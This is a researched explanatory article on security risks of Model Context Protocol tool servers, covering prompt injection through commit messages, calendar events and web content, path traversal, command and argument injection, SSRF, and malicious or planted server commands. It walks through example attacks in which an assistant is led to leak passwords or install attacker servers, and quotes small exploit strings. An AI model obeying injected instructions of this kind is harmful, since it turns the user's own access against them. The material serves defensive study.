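# Security risks of tool integrations that connect AI models to files and external services

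## How AI models are connected to files and services

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or send an e-mail on its own. Instead, an application looks in the model's output for a request in an agreed format, carries out the request with ordinary software, and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Developers call each operation that the application offers a *tool*, and the model's written request to run one a *tool call*. Tools let a model change a program rather than only describe the change, but they also let a mistaken or manipulated model delete or leak files.

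Most of these connections run over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that AI applications use to find and call external tools. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created it at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the company released it in November 2024. Until then, a developer who wanted five applications to work with ten services needed up to fifty separate connectors. With a common protocol, each service needs one server, and every application that supports the protocol can use it. OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025, and Google announced its support in April. In December 2025 Anthropic donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, the donation was meant to keep the protocol's governance vendor-neutral.

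The current specification dates from 28 July 2026 and is the largest revision since launch, according to the release-candidate announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026). In earlier versions, the two sides opened a session with a handshake and referred to it in every later message. Each request now carries everything needed to process it, so a busy service can spread requests over many machines. The revision also tightened the authorization rules. The next revision is due on 30 March 2027, changed from an earlier target of December 2026, according to the roadmap from Model Context Protocol (2026).

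Developers build on the protocol with software development kits (SDKs), libraries that handle the message format for them. The July release post from Model Context Protocol (2026) reports close to half a billion downloads of the main SDKs a month. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, gives a figure of over 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year. It also reports more than 950 servers in Claude's directory of connectors. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users because automated build systems fetch the same library repeatedly. Anthropic reports that millions of people use the directory's servers every day, which is better evidence of everyday use.

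### Host, client and server

The *host* is the application that runs the model and manages its tool connections, such as a chat program or a code editor. A *Model Context Protocol (MCP) server* is a program that offers tools or data to the model. An *MCP client* is a part of the host that holds the connection to one server, so a host with four connections has four clients. The protocol's *Architecture overview* explains this using the editor Visual Studio Code as an example.

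Suppose a developer uses an AI assistant inside a code editor and has connected it to two servers from the protocol's collection of reference servers. One is a file server, which can read, write, move and search files. The other works with Git, the program that most software projects use to record their history. A project under Git is a *repository*, and each recorded change is a *commit*, which includes a message by the person who made it. The Git server's documentation, *Git*, lists twelve tools, including `git_log`, which returns past commits, and `git_commit`, which records a new one.

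Both servers can be restricted. The file server works only in allowed directories. According to its documentation, *Filesystem*, the user can list these when starting the server, or the host can supply and update the list through a protocol feature named Roots. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the maintainers have since deprecated Roots and suggest server configuration or tool parameters instead. The Git server never used Roots and has a start-up option, `--repository`, that confines it to one repository. In the example, the developer has limited both servers to a single project, a small web shop.

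The host holds the conversation, and under the design principles in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read all of it or see into other servers. This protects the developer's privacy, but it also means the Git server cannot check whether a call matches anything the developer asked for.

The Model Context Protocol transport specification defines two standard ways to send messages between client and server, and the messages have the same meaning in both. In the *STDIO transport*, the client starts the server as a process on the user's own machine, writes messages to the process's standard input and reads replies from its standard output, one message per line. Starting a program this way carries risks even before any tool call. Both of the developer's servers use this transport. In the *Streamable HTTP transport*, the server is already running,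 usually on a company's computers, and the client sends each message as a web request to a single address. A STDIO server typically has one client, but a remote server has many and must tell them apart, normally by a token that each client attaches to its requests.

Some HTTP servers run on the user's own machine, but a malicious website can reach them through DNS rebinding. The attacker repoints the site's domain name at the user's computer, which lets a page open in the user's browser communicate with the local server. The Model Context Protocol therefore requires HTTP servers to check which website a request comes from, and recommends that local servers listen only on localhost, the machine's internal address.

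### One tool call from start to finish

Before the developer types anything, the client sends each server a `tools/list` request. The server returns an entry for each tool, with a name, a plain-language description, and an *input schema*, a machine-readable description of the arguments the tool accepts. The schema for `git_log` has a required text field, `repo_path`, for the repository's location, and optional fields such as `max_count` and `start_timestamp`. An entry may also include annotations, such as a hint that the tool is read-only. The server's author chooses all of this text. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* page requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because the protocol does not force a tool to behave as its entry describes.

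The host then merges the lists from all its servers and places the result in the model's *context*, the text available to the model when it writes. Some hosts load entries only as they become relevant, but hosts commonly load everything. According to a complaint in the August roadmap post from Model Context Protocol (2026), a model connected to a server with a hundred tools has to process the whole catalogue before the user asks a question. The developer gives no permission for this step beyond the original decision to connect the server. Yet the context now contains text by two outside authors, which will stay there for every question that follows.

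Now the developer asks, "What has changed in the shop since yesterday?" The model writes a call to `git_log`. The client wraps it in a message that looks like this without its bookkeeping fields:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "git_log",
    "arguments": {
      "repo_path": "/home/dev/shop",
      "start_timestamp": "yesterday"
    }
  }
}
```

The model, not the developer, chose the tool and its arguments. It based that choice on everything in its context, of which the developer's question was only one part. The MCP term for such tools is *model-controlled*. The model needs no permission to write a call, because the call is only text until a program acts on it.

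Before the client sends the message, the host can ask the user to approve the call. The Model Context Protocol tools page recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, and that the host show the arguments first so that the user can spot data being leaked. These are recommendations ("should" in technical standards), not requirements ("must"), and the protocol leaves the design of the interface to the host. Many users would tire of approving every `git_log` call. If the host doesn't ask, the developer never consents to that particular call, which somebody else composed.

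The Git server receives the tool's name and arguments, checks them, and runs the command. A local server has the permissions of its own process, and because the developer's editor started that process, it normally has the same access to the disk as the developer. The operating system treats the server's file reads as the developer's own, so any narrower limit has to come from the server's code. The Git server's code compares `repo_path` with the repository named at start-up and refuses any path outside it. A remote server has the permissions of the account its token belongs to, but the model supplies the arguments in both cases.

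Finally, the server returns a result, here a list of commits with their authors, dates and messages, and the host adds it to the context. Errors are returned as text in the same way, so if `repo_path` is wrong, the model can correct the call and try again. The model may now answer the developer or write another call, perhaps to have the file server open a file that one of the commits mentions. The commit messages were written by the project's contributors, who in a public project can be anyone whose change the maintainers accepted.

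Under the July 2026 revision, a server that must maintain state between calls, such as an open database transaction, can no longer rely on a session. Instead, it returns an identifier, which the model copies into later calls as an ordinary argument. The maintainers like this because the model can see the identifier and pass it from tool to tool. However, the model now also supplies the value that specifies whose shopping basket or transaction a call refers to. The guidance on the tools page is therefore that a server with user accounts should treat the identifier only as a name and check the caller's authorization on every call.

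### Instructions and data in one stream

By this point the context holds the host's own instructions, the tool descriptions, the developer's question and the commit messages, and the model reads all of it as a single sequence of text. Hosts mark where each part begins, and AI companies train their models to give more weight to the user than to a tool's output, but no program enforces that ranking. An ordinary database program can keep commands separate from data, so a customer's surname that looks like a command does no harm, but a language model has no such separation.

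*Prompt injection* exploits this by placing text in material the model reads to make the model follow an attacker's instructions. For example, one of yesterday's commit messages in the shop project might end with a note telling AI assistants to include the contents of the project's password file in their next commit message, "for the audit". The developer reads a summary of the day's commits, notices nothing odd, and an hour later asks the assistant to commit some finished work. If the model obeys the note, it has the file server read the password file and then calls `git_commit` with the passwords in the `message` argument. When the developer next publishes the repository, the attacker can read them there. A well-trained model will often ignore such a note, but obeying it once is enough to expose the passwords.

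The attacker in this example had no access to the developer's disk, but the assistant and its servers did, and they used it on the attacker's behalf. Security engineers call a program a *confused deputy* when it is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Each server worked as documented. The file server read a file in an allowed directory, and the Git server recorded a commit in the right repository, both with the developer's permissions.

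The risks of connecting models to files and services do not depend on the Model Context Protocol (MCP). OpenAI gave its models function calling in 2023, and ChatGPT had plug-ins before MCP existed. A chat program with a built-in connector to the user's e-mail, or an editor that lets its assistant open project files directly, also exposes the model to outside text while letting it act with the user's authority. A post on tool annotations from Model Context Protocol (2026) discusses a demonstration in which an attacker's instructions were placed in the description of a calendar event, a calendar server brought them into the model's context, and a tool for running code on the user's machine carried them out. According to the post, the code tool was the critical part, and such a tool is equally dangerous whether it is added through MCP or built into the host application. The post says that MCP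 makes it convenient to combine tools from several servers in one session, as people routinely do, and that the risk is a property of the session as a whole.

A server should handle a file path from the model as a website handles text that a stranger types into a form. This applies even to a local server that communicates only with the user's own editor. The user has no wish to attack their own machine, but the model writes the arguments sent to the server, and any text in its context may have shaped them, including text written by strangers.

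The Git server's documentation now warns that, without the `--repository` option, the server will read and change any repository its process can reach, because each call names its own `repo_path`. It advises users to set the option whenever they work with prompts or content they do not fully trust. Almost any project with outside contributors contains such content. The option protects the developer only if the server correctly compares the requested path with the permitted one.

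## Flaws in how servers handle file paths, commands and web addresses

Until December 2025, the Git server did not compare the two paths. A developer could start it with `--repository` set to the web shop, and the server would still accept a tool call naming another repository on the disk. A researcher at Cyata, which sells security software for AI agents, found this defect while reading the code. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes it and two other defects in the same server.

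Flaws in handling file paths, commands and web addresses all arise when a server passes a value from a tool call to a sensitive operation, such as opening a file or running a program, without checking it. Security researchers call these flaws *taint-style* because they find them by tracing untrusted, or "tainted", data through a program. Web applications have had such flaws for decades, but in a tool server an attacker can supply the value through prompt injection, without connecting to the server.

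### Paths that lead outside the permitted directory

A *path traversal* flaw lets a request reach files outside the directory it was meant to stay in. It occurs when the server doesn't check that a path leads somewhere inside the permitted directory. The textbook example uses `..`, which means "the directory above". The path `/home/dev/shop/../.ssh` starts in the shop project but ends in the directory that holds the developer's login keys.

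The Git server's first defect could be exploited without that trick. The server opened whatever repository the tool call gave as `repo_path` and ignored the value of `--repository`. GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, keeps a database of security advisories listed by CVE number, the public identifier of a vulnerability. According to its entry *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), tool calls could operate on any other repository that the server process could access. An injected note in the shop project could therefore have led the assistant to read the history of a confidential project in the next directory, even though the developer had set `--repository` to prevent this. The repaired server resolves both paths to their real locations and refuses the call unless the requested path lies within the configured one.

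The second defect was in `git_init`, a tool that created new repositories. The server's other tools worked only in existing repositories, which kept most of the disk out of their reach, but `git_init` could turn any directory into a repository. In Cyata's example, an attacker could have the assistant do this to the `.ssh` directory and then use the other Git tools to read its files into the model's context. The attacker would still need another tool to send the files out.

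Cyata's team also found a way to delete files with `git_init`. They committed a file on a new branch, which is a separate line of a project's history, and then switched back to the original branch. Since the original branch did not contain the file, Git removed it from the directory and kept a copy only in its own records. The maintainers fixed this by removing `git_init`, because the server is meant to work only on existing repositories, as GitLab's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025) explains.

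A server that checks paths against its allowed directories can still do so incorrectly. In July 2025 the maintainers of Anthropic's file server fixed two flaws that allowed access outside its allowed directories. Beber had reported both in *EscapeRoute* for the security company Cymulate. Cymulate's *Frequently Asked Questions* traces one of them, CVE-2025-53110, to naive prefix matching, in which a program tests only whether one path begins with the same characters as another. If `/home/dev/shop` is allowed, then `/home/dev/shop-private` also passes, even though it is a different directory. A correct check compares whole directory names.

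The other escape, CVE-2025-53109, used symbolic links, which are directory entries that point to a file or directory somewhere else. A link called `notes` may be inside the shop project but open a file anywhere on the disk. Git can store such links, so a developer may download one with a project. The server has to follow any links before it checks whether a path is inside the project. Cymulate warns that this flaw could lead to code execution, which is plausible if the server can also write files, because the computer runs some of the files outside the project. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) recommends installing version 2025.7.1.

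The check also has to cover every argument that can contain a path. After the Git server's maintainers had secured `repo_path`, the `git_add` tool was still vulnerable through its `files` argument, which lists the files to include in the next commit. The library function behind the tool accepted paths containing `..`. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026), a call could add a sensitive file from outside the repository, and a later commit and upload could publish it. The fix replaced that function with Git's own `add` command, which rejects files outside the repository.

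Servers sometimes build file paths from input that doesn't look like a path. Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026, *VIPER-MCP*) found a server for project messages whose tool takes a web address, extracts a project number from it and uses that number to build a file path. The developer assumed the value would be a number, but no code enforced this, so an address with a string of `..` in place of the number produced a path outside the message directory.

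### Values that become commands or options

Many servers do little more than run command-line programs. The easiest way to run such a program is to build a line of text and pass it to the *shell*, the program that interprets typed commands. But the shell gives some characters special meaning. A semicolon starts a new command, and `$(...)` runs the text between the brackets as a command. *Command injection* occurs when a server puts a value from a tool call into the line without neutralising these characters. An attacker who controls that value can then run commands with all the permissions of the server process.

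Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Unsafe by Flow*, describe a text-editing server with a tool for viewing files. When the path leads to a directory, the server lists its contents with a shell command that begins like this:

```
find "${filePath}" -type f
```

The server checks that the path is absolute, meaning it starts from the top of the file system. An absolute path can still contain `$(...)`, and the shell runs any command inside it, even within double quotation marks. The printed code also requires the directory to exist, so the attacker would first need a directory with such a name on the disk, which a downloaded project could contain.

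The Framelink server for the design program Figma had a similar flaw and far more users. To fetch a design, it inserted the file's identifier, unchecked, into a command for the download program `curl`. Kennedy (2026), in *Classic Vulnerabilities Meet AI Infrastructure*, reports over 600,000 downloads of the server and notes that an attacker could write the instructions in a Figma design or comment, which a coding assistant would then read. Sun and colleagues found a file-writing tool in Bytebot, a program that lets a model operate a desktop computer, that inserted the file's path into commands run with administrator rights. A crafted path gave them full control inside the container, the isolated environment where Bytebot runs.

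The usual repair is to start the program directly and pass it a list of separate arguments. No shell interprets the arguments, so a semicolon is just a character in a file name. Sun and colleagues compare this repair with the two others they saw most often, which are accepting only values from a fixed list and resolving paths before comparing them with a permitted directory. They judge passing separate arguments the strongest because it removes the point where injection happens. A fixed list protects the server only if it is complete, and a path check works only if it comes after every step that changes the path.

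Separate arguments leave one gap, however, as the Git server's third defect demonstrates. Its `git_diff` tool compares the current state of a project with another version, which the call names in the argument `target`. The code was a single line:

```python
return repo.git.diff(f"--unified={context_lines}", target)
```

The library passes `target` to Git as a separate argument, without using a shell. But Git, like most command-line programs, treats an argument that starts with a hyphen as an option, so supplied data can be read as an option. This flaw is called *argument injection*. Git's `--output` option saves the comparison to a named file. Cyata set `target` to this option followed by the path of the user's `.bashrc`, a settings file that the shell loads when it starts. Git then overwrote the file with the comparison, which was usually empty.

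GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) reports that `git_checkout`, which switches between versions, also had this defect. The repaired server rejects any value that starts with a hyphen, then uses Git to check that the value names a real version before running the command. Cyata's team also combined the Git server's defects with the file server to run their own commands, an attack that requires both.

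### Web addresses that lead to internal systems

Tools that fetch web pages have a similar weakness called *server-side request forgery* (SSRF), in which an attacker chooses the addresses that a program sends network requests to. The attacker supplies all or part of a web address, and the server doesn't check whether it should connect to the machine at that address. An attacker can use a server inside a company network to open internal pages that nobody outside can reach. If the tool returns what it fetched, the contents enter the model's context.

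The consequences can be worse on rented cloud machines. Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways* describes a flaw that researchers at the security company BlueRock found in Microsoft's MarkItDown server, which converts documents and web pages into plain formatted text. The server accepted any address, including those of local files. On Amazon's cloud, each machine can look up information about itself, including access credentials, from a service at an internal address. If the machine used the older version of this service, an attacker could make MarkItDown fetch the credentials and might then take over the cloud account. The newer version protects better against such requests.

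Microsoft replied that the scenario posed no significant risk to its customers, since a user would have to deliberately use the feature in a way it was not designed for. That reasoning is fair when the user types in every address. But when an assistant uses the converter as a tool, the model writes the address and may take it from a page it has just read.

SSRF is harder to fix than the other three weaknesses because the text of an address does not determine where a request will go. Markdownify, another conversion server, at first checked only that the address was not empty. Its developer then limited requests to ordinary web addresses and blocked private network addresses, but a user soon pointed out that the new check could still be bypassed (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*). In general, an attacker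 can register a harmless-looking domain name and point it at an internal machine, or set up a public page that redirects there. A server is safe from this only if it checks the numerical address it is about to connect to, and checks again after every redirect.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that, by October 2026, security teams at five organisations had repaired this type of flaw in their own servers after hearing of it from the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin. Google's database server did not adequately restrict redirects and did not check the IP addresses of its targets, so a crafted path could steer its requests to internal systems. Google added lists of allowed and blocked address ranges and protection against DNS rebinding, in which a domain name's target changes between the check and the connection. The vector-database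 company Weaviate restricted an endpoint setting to Google's own hosts. DINUM, the French state's digital directorate, and the Indonesian city of Tangerang also repaired their servers.

JPMorgan's documentation server had two tools that fetched content. One checked the domain against a list of permitted ones, but the other fetched any address the caller supplied. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so JPMorgan's changes introduced the flaw.

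Mohiuddin predicted in May that teams with no shared code or owner would all make this mistake, and regards the five repairs as confirmation. The repairs do suggest that the mistake is easy to make, even for organisations with large security teams. But Mohiuddin went looking for this flaw, so the five cases don't show what share of servers have it.

### How common the flaws are

Several studies have tried to measure that share, and their results depend heavily on what they count. At one extreme, Kennedy cites a 2025 survey of 2,614 servers by the security company Endor Labs, in which 82% used file operations prone to path traversal and 34% used functions related to command injection. These figures include servers that use such operations safely. A file server has to open files, so it counts toward the 82% even if it checks every path correctly.

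Other researchers looked for actual flaws and checked a sample or all of their findings. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the source code of servers in the protocol's public registry for suspicious patterns and labelled some of the findings by hand. Hou and colleagues traced how data moves through each program and reviewed the possible flaws by hand. Sun and colleagues began with a similar trace, then connected an AI agent to the running server and had a model write and revise requests until one caused visible harm. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested live servers on the internet in July 2026 without examining their source code.

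| Study | Servers examined | Confirmation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | 14,353 in the public registry | 42 findings of each type labelled by hand; 7 real for command injection, 30 for unchecked fetching | After correction, 0.18% of servers with command injection and 0.95% with unchecked fetching |
| Hou and colleagues | 15,452 code repositories | Manual review of 549 candidates | 118 flaws in 87 servers (0.56%) |
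| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 code repositories | Every flaw triggered on a running server | 106 previously unknown flaws |
| *Exposed by Design* | 414 live servers | Tests against the running server | 68 reportable flaws |

Kraishan's scanner flagged 1.06% of servers for command injection, six times the figure after hand-labelling, because a pattern cannot show whether a value reaches the shell. The raw figure for unchecked fetching, 1.33%, was much closer to the corrected one. Kraishan did all the labelling alone, read at most 40 files from each repository and had no category for path traversal, so the corrected figures are probably too low. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), which also covers flaws that span several tools, confirmed 124 of 150 sampled reports, a higher rate than Kraishan's.

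The studies' findings also differ on which flaw is more common. In Kraishan's census, unchecked fetching affects about five times as many servers as command injection, whereas 111 of the 118 flaws that Hou and colleagues confirmed let an attacker run code and only two were SSRF. Different definitions probably explain much of this gap. Kraishan counted code that fetches an address without validating it, while Hou and colleagues rejected 122 candidates because the user's input did not control the target of the request and another 53 because the target was effectively fixed. Among the flaws with CVE numbers that Sun and colleagues list, about half are command injections and about a third are path traversals. The 53 publicly reported server flaws that Shi and colleagues collected show a similar mix, with 27 command injections, nine path traversals and three cases of SSRF.

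All three source-code studies found rates below 1% of servers for command injection, path traversal or SSRF. These are minimum rates, since each method misses some flaws. Sun and colleagues counted only new flaws of three types, in servers that their system could start. Their system triggered a flaw in 120 of 130 servers known to be vulnerable, but 67 of the 130 were known because the same system had found them. The rate among live servers looks much higher, at up to one in six, but the 68 flaws found there include injection into the prompt templates that servers can offer, which none of the source-code studies looked for.

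A rate per server is also a poor measure of the risk per user. At least half the servers in Kraishan's census have no more than one star on GitHub, the site's measure of popularity, and many of them may have no users. The official Git server, the official file server and the Figma server had a great many users, and all three had flaws of these kinds.

Developers cannot rely on ordinary scanning software to find these flaws. Hou and colleagues tested several programs on 32 known cases. Their own program found 30, while CodeQL, a widely used general-purpose analyser, found one. CodeQL's standard rules did not treat a tool's arguments as outside input, so it did not trace them.

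### Warnings in tool descriptions

In July 2026, Shi and colleagues tried warning the model instead of fixing the flawed server. Tool descriptions rarely contain such warnings; among 1,856 tools from 100 popular servers, only 7% had any security guidance in their descriptions.

The SpellSmith system reads a tool's name, description and input schema and estimates which arguments could be dangerous and how. It then rewrites the description to state what sensitive operation the tool performs, which arguments may carry untrusted input, which flaws are likely and which calls the model should refuse. Before a call is sent, a second step, called reflection, prompts the model to reconsider it given the user's request and the proposed arguments.

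To test the system, they wrote 792 malicious requests based on the 53 reported flaws, many disguised with known techniques for getting round a model's refusals. The requests covered 130 tools on 45 servers. They tested only GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The table gives the share of attack attempts that succeeded.

| Warning in the description | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
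| None | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| General warning about taint-style flaws | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| Warning about the wrong flaw | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| Warning about the flaw that SpellSmith identified | 6.69% | 0.04% |

With both measures in place, only one of the 792 requests ever succeeded. Reflection alone worked better than any description alone, but it requires an extra step in the host, so a server developer cannot add it by editing a description.

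The most surprising result is in the third row, where a warning about the wrong flaw worked better than a correct general warning and nearly as well as a warning about the right flaw. The descriptions therefore seem to work largely by making the model more cautious about using the tool. The success rates don't show how many legitimate calls a more cautious model would refuse, because every request in the test was an attack.

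For a user who depends on a server and cannot change its code, a large reduction in successful attacks is worth having. Shi and colleagues also present the method as about as effective as repairing the code, with much less work. The repairs they examined changed 204 lines on average, and four of 41 repaired flaws remained exploitable. But a developer can reproduce a gap in a code check, close it and test for it from then on. The Git server, for example, now rejects any `target` that begins with a hyphen, regardless of the conversation. The effect of a warning on a model depends on everything else in the model's context, some of which the attacker may have written.

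An attacker can also reword a request until it works. Sun and colleagues tested a server with a command injection flaw in a Git tool. At first the model protected the server without any warning, by escaping the quotation marks or replacing the odd-looking path with a normal one. The attacking system reworded its request in response to these changes, eventually presenting the path as text to copy exactly, and the injected command had run by the eighth round. The 792 requests in the SpellSmith test were not adapted to the defence in this way, so the 0.04% may not hold against an attacker who adapts.

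Some attacks do not involve a model. Kennedy notes that a malicious website could use DNS rebinding to reach the Figma server on a visitor's computer and run commands there without contacting the assistant. No model would read the tool's description before such a request arrived, so only a check in the server's code could stop it.

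## Installing and starting a tool server

A local server can do damage before the model calls any of its tools, because the host first has to run it as a program. To add the Git server, the developer of the web shop puts an entry like this into the editor's MCP configuration file:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "git": {
      "command": "uvx",
      "args": ["mcp-server-git", "--repository", "/home/dev/shop"]
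    }
  }
}
```

The editor runs the program named under `command` and passes it the arguments. Here that program is `uvx`, which runs Python packages. It downloads the Git server if the machine has no copy, then runs it with the developer's permissions.

The client cannot tell whether a command starts an MCP server until the command is running. *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, a technical post by the software-security vendor OX Security, gives the example of `rm`, the Unix command that deletes files. The client runs `rm`, which deletes the files, and reports an error only afterward, when no server has answered.

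Running the command in a configuration entry is no different from starting any other program, as long as the user chooses the command. A developer who can edit the configuration file could type the same command into a terminal, so the entry doesn't let them do anything new. The entry allows *remote code execution*, an attacker's ability to run their own commands on someone else's machine, when another person can influence it. That person might be a visitor to a web application that lets visitors add servers, someone who creates an installation link that fills in the entry, or someone who writes a web page that an assistant reads before it edits the file. The security company Penligent attributes the danger to this flow of data from untrusted content to the function that starts a process.

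### Four ways to plant a command

In April 2026, OX Security reported that many products let outsiders choose the command that starts a tool server. Its *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* sorts the cases into four families.

The simplest attack uses a settings page. Many programs for building AI agents run on a shared machine and let people add MCP servers through a browser. If the form accepts a STDIO entry, anyone who can fill it in can run a program on that machine. LiteLLM, which forwards requests to different companies' models, required a login to add a server. Bisheng, a platform for AI applications, did too, but anyone could register. Langflow gave a session token even to visitors without an account. With GPT Researcher, a research assistant that people can run locally, a victim only had to open a malicious web page to trigger the command.

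Two products, Flowise and Upsonic, tried to prevent this by permitting only certain programs. Flowise also removed special characters from the input. But both permitted `npx`, which downloads and runs JavaScript packages. Its `-c` option runs any command given to it. OX's researchers could not enter the command `touch` directly, so they entered `npx` with the arguments `-c` and `touch /tmp/pwn`, and Flowise ran the command.

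The third family uses prompt injection. Windsurf is a code editor whose assistant can write to the editor's own MCP configuration file. In OX's attack, the victim copies a harmless-looking prompt from a website, and the site serves different content to Windsurf than to the victim's browser. Hidden instructions in that content make the assistant add a new server, and Windsurf starts it immediately without showing the change. Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot all required at least one approval from the user before changing the file. OX's summary lists both Cursor and Windsurf as open to attack without a click, but the advisory lists only Windsurf.

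In the last family, the web page offers no STDIO option, but the program behind it still accepts STDIO as a connection type. Letta, a platform for agents with long-term memory, let customers add only remote servers through its interface. OX's researchers intercepted the request that the page sent when they pressed "Test connection", changed the connection type to STDIO and added a command, which Letta's production servers ran. DocsGPT, which answers questions about documents, had the same flaw.

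The table lists the products with the responses that OX has published.

| How the command gets in | Products with a repair or warning | Other affected products |
|---|---|---|
| Through a settings page or an open interface | LiteLLM and Bisheng (patched) | Agent Zero, Fay, GPT Researcher, Jaaz, LangBot, Langchain-Chatchat, Langflow |
| Through the arguments of a permitted program | Upsonic (warning added) | Flowise |
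| Through prompt injection | None | Windsurf |
| Through a hidden STDIO option | DocsGPT and Letta (patched on their own websites) | None |

### Confirmed attacks and estimated exposure

OX's researchers ran commands on six live platforms with real users, including Letta's. This is the strongest evidence in the research because it shows that companies had deployed vulnerable software in services that outsiders could reach. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post by the developer of a competing security product, states that OX took over thousands of public servers, but OX reports running commands only on the six platforms.

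The much larger numbers in the headlines are estimates of exposure. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* (2026) reports that OX found about 7,000 servers with active STDIO connections at public internet addresses and extrapolated to 200,000. flyingpenguin puts the exact count at 7,374 and says it came from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. A STDIO connection has no network address, so a scan can find only applications that might start a STDIO server. It cannot show whether a stranger could change the command in each one.

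*MCP Servers on the Internet*, from the internet-scanning company Censys, counted 12,520 reachable MCP services at 8,758 addresses on 28 April 2026. That makes several thousand public servers plausible. It does not support multiplying the number of public servers by 27 to reach 200,000, and OX itself says only "up to" 200,000.

The figure of 150 million downloads is even less informative. flyingpenguin breaks it down into 73 million for the official Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, a popular library for building servers, but OX's report page, *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, attributes all 150 million to the MCP SDKs in four languages. If the breakdown is right, the total counts some installations twice, since installing FastMCP also installs the Python SDK. Either way, the total includes applications that this attack cannot affect because they only start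 fixed commands. For comparison, Practical DevSecOps, a training company, cites an official count of 97 million SDK downloads in one month at the end of 2025.

### Whether the software kits should restrict commands

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic replied that starting commands is an explicit part of how STDIO servers work and that "this design does represent a secure default". The developers of LangChain, a widely used library for AI applications, said that whoever builds the application is responsible for checking input. FastMCP's developers did not consider the behaviour a vulnerability, because under the MCP specification the STDIO transport starts a process by design. Cursor pointed out that its users must accept any edit to the configuration file. Google called the behaviour a known issue in Gemini CLI and planned no near-term fix.

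OX wanted the SDKs to restrict which commands a configuration could run. It proposed having developers list the permitted commands for users to choose from. It also proposed that the SDK reject arbitrary commands unless a developer turned on a setting named `allow_unsafe_command_execution`. Its other suggestions were to block high-risk programs by default, or to start servers only from a manifest, a file that declares in advance what to run. A change in the SDKs would reach every product built on them. OX's researchers argue in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* that it is unrealistic to expect tens of thousands of developers to find and fix the problem separately.

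The range of affected products supports OX's argument. Code that passes a stranger's command to the SDK looks almost the same as code that passes a fixed command, and the SDK gives no warning. Flowise's developers knew about the risk and wrote a filter, but it still left a gap.

But Flowise is also evidence against one of OX's proposals, a list of permitted programs. A useful list has to include `npx`, `uvx` or `python` because many servers start with one of them, but each of these programs can run whatever code its arguments specify. A software developer commenting on Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* adds that an attacker who supplies both the command and the server can move the malicious code into the server. A list of complete commands, including their arguments, would block both attacks, but somebody has to write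 one for each product, and the SDK's maintainers cannot do that for servers they have never seen.

The case for the proposed setting is stronger. It would not have stopped the Windsurf attack, because developers of code editors would turn it on for users who expect to run servers they choose. But Letta and DocsGPT had no reason to let customers start programs on their machines. A developer who must write "unsafe" into the code of a web service might notice the problem, and a reviewer can search for the word. Existing programs would need a small change to keep working.

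Anthropic's phrase "secure default" suits an application that one person runs on their own machine with commands they chose, but it suits a web application poorly because the person who fills in the form does not own the machine. Still, the SDK cannot identify who supplied a command, so the application's developer has to check that regardless of what the SDK does.

OX Security also overstates how far the problem reaches. Its *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* claims that any developer who builds on the SDKs "unknowingly inherits this exposure". But OX's own example of intended use, in which the developer sets the command in advance, is not exposed. Smimite used the advisory to audit a server and, in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, also considers the technical finding narrower than its headline.

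Most of the maintainers' later changes relevant to this dispute are in the documentation. After OX's first report, Anthropic added advice to use STDIO adapters with caution. Model Context Protocol's security policy now states that starting a malicious server is enough to let it run arbitrary code, and that "The SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox". Anyone who runs servers with reduced permissions must enforce the limits themselves.

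None of the main changes in the July 2026 revision limits STDIO commands. In *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026) argues that the revision as a whole moves security work from the protocol to developers. According to Model Context Protocol, isolating STDIO processes was still a topic for the project's Security Interest Group in November.

### Packages that turn malicious

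An attacker doesn't need to influence the configuration entry if the user willingly installs the attacker's server. Postmark, a service that sends e-mail for other companies' applications, offers its official MCP server on GitHub. In 2025 a developer using the name "phanpak" published a copy as `postmark-mcp` on npm, the public library of JavaScript packages.

According to Koi Security, which discovered the attack, the first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every outgoing e-mail to an address the attacker controlled. The Hacker News (2025) dates that version to 17 September 2025 and reports that researchers described this as the first malicious MCP server found in actual use. The attack needed no malicious tool description or prompt injection, because the added code ran whenever the model used the tool to send an e-mail.

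Such e-mails can contain invoices, internal memos and password resets. Koi estimated that between 3,000 and 15,000 of them may have been exposed, but Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails* notes that the true number is unknown and may be smaller. The estimate rests on weekly download counts. Paubox, which sells secure e-mail, reports a total of 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared from npm, which is consistent with 1,500 a week only if almost all of them came within about a week.

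The developer deleted the package after Koi contacted them, but this did not remove it from machines where it was already installed. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, appeared on 26 September, nine days after the altered version.

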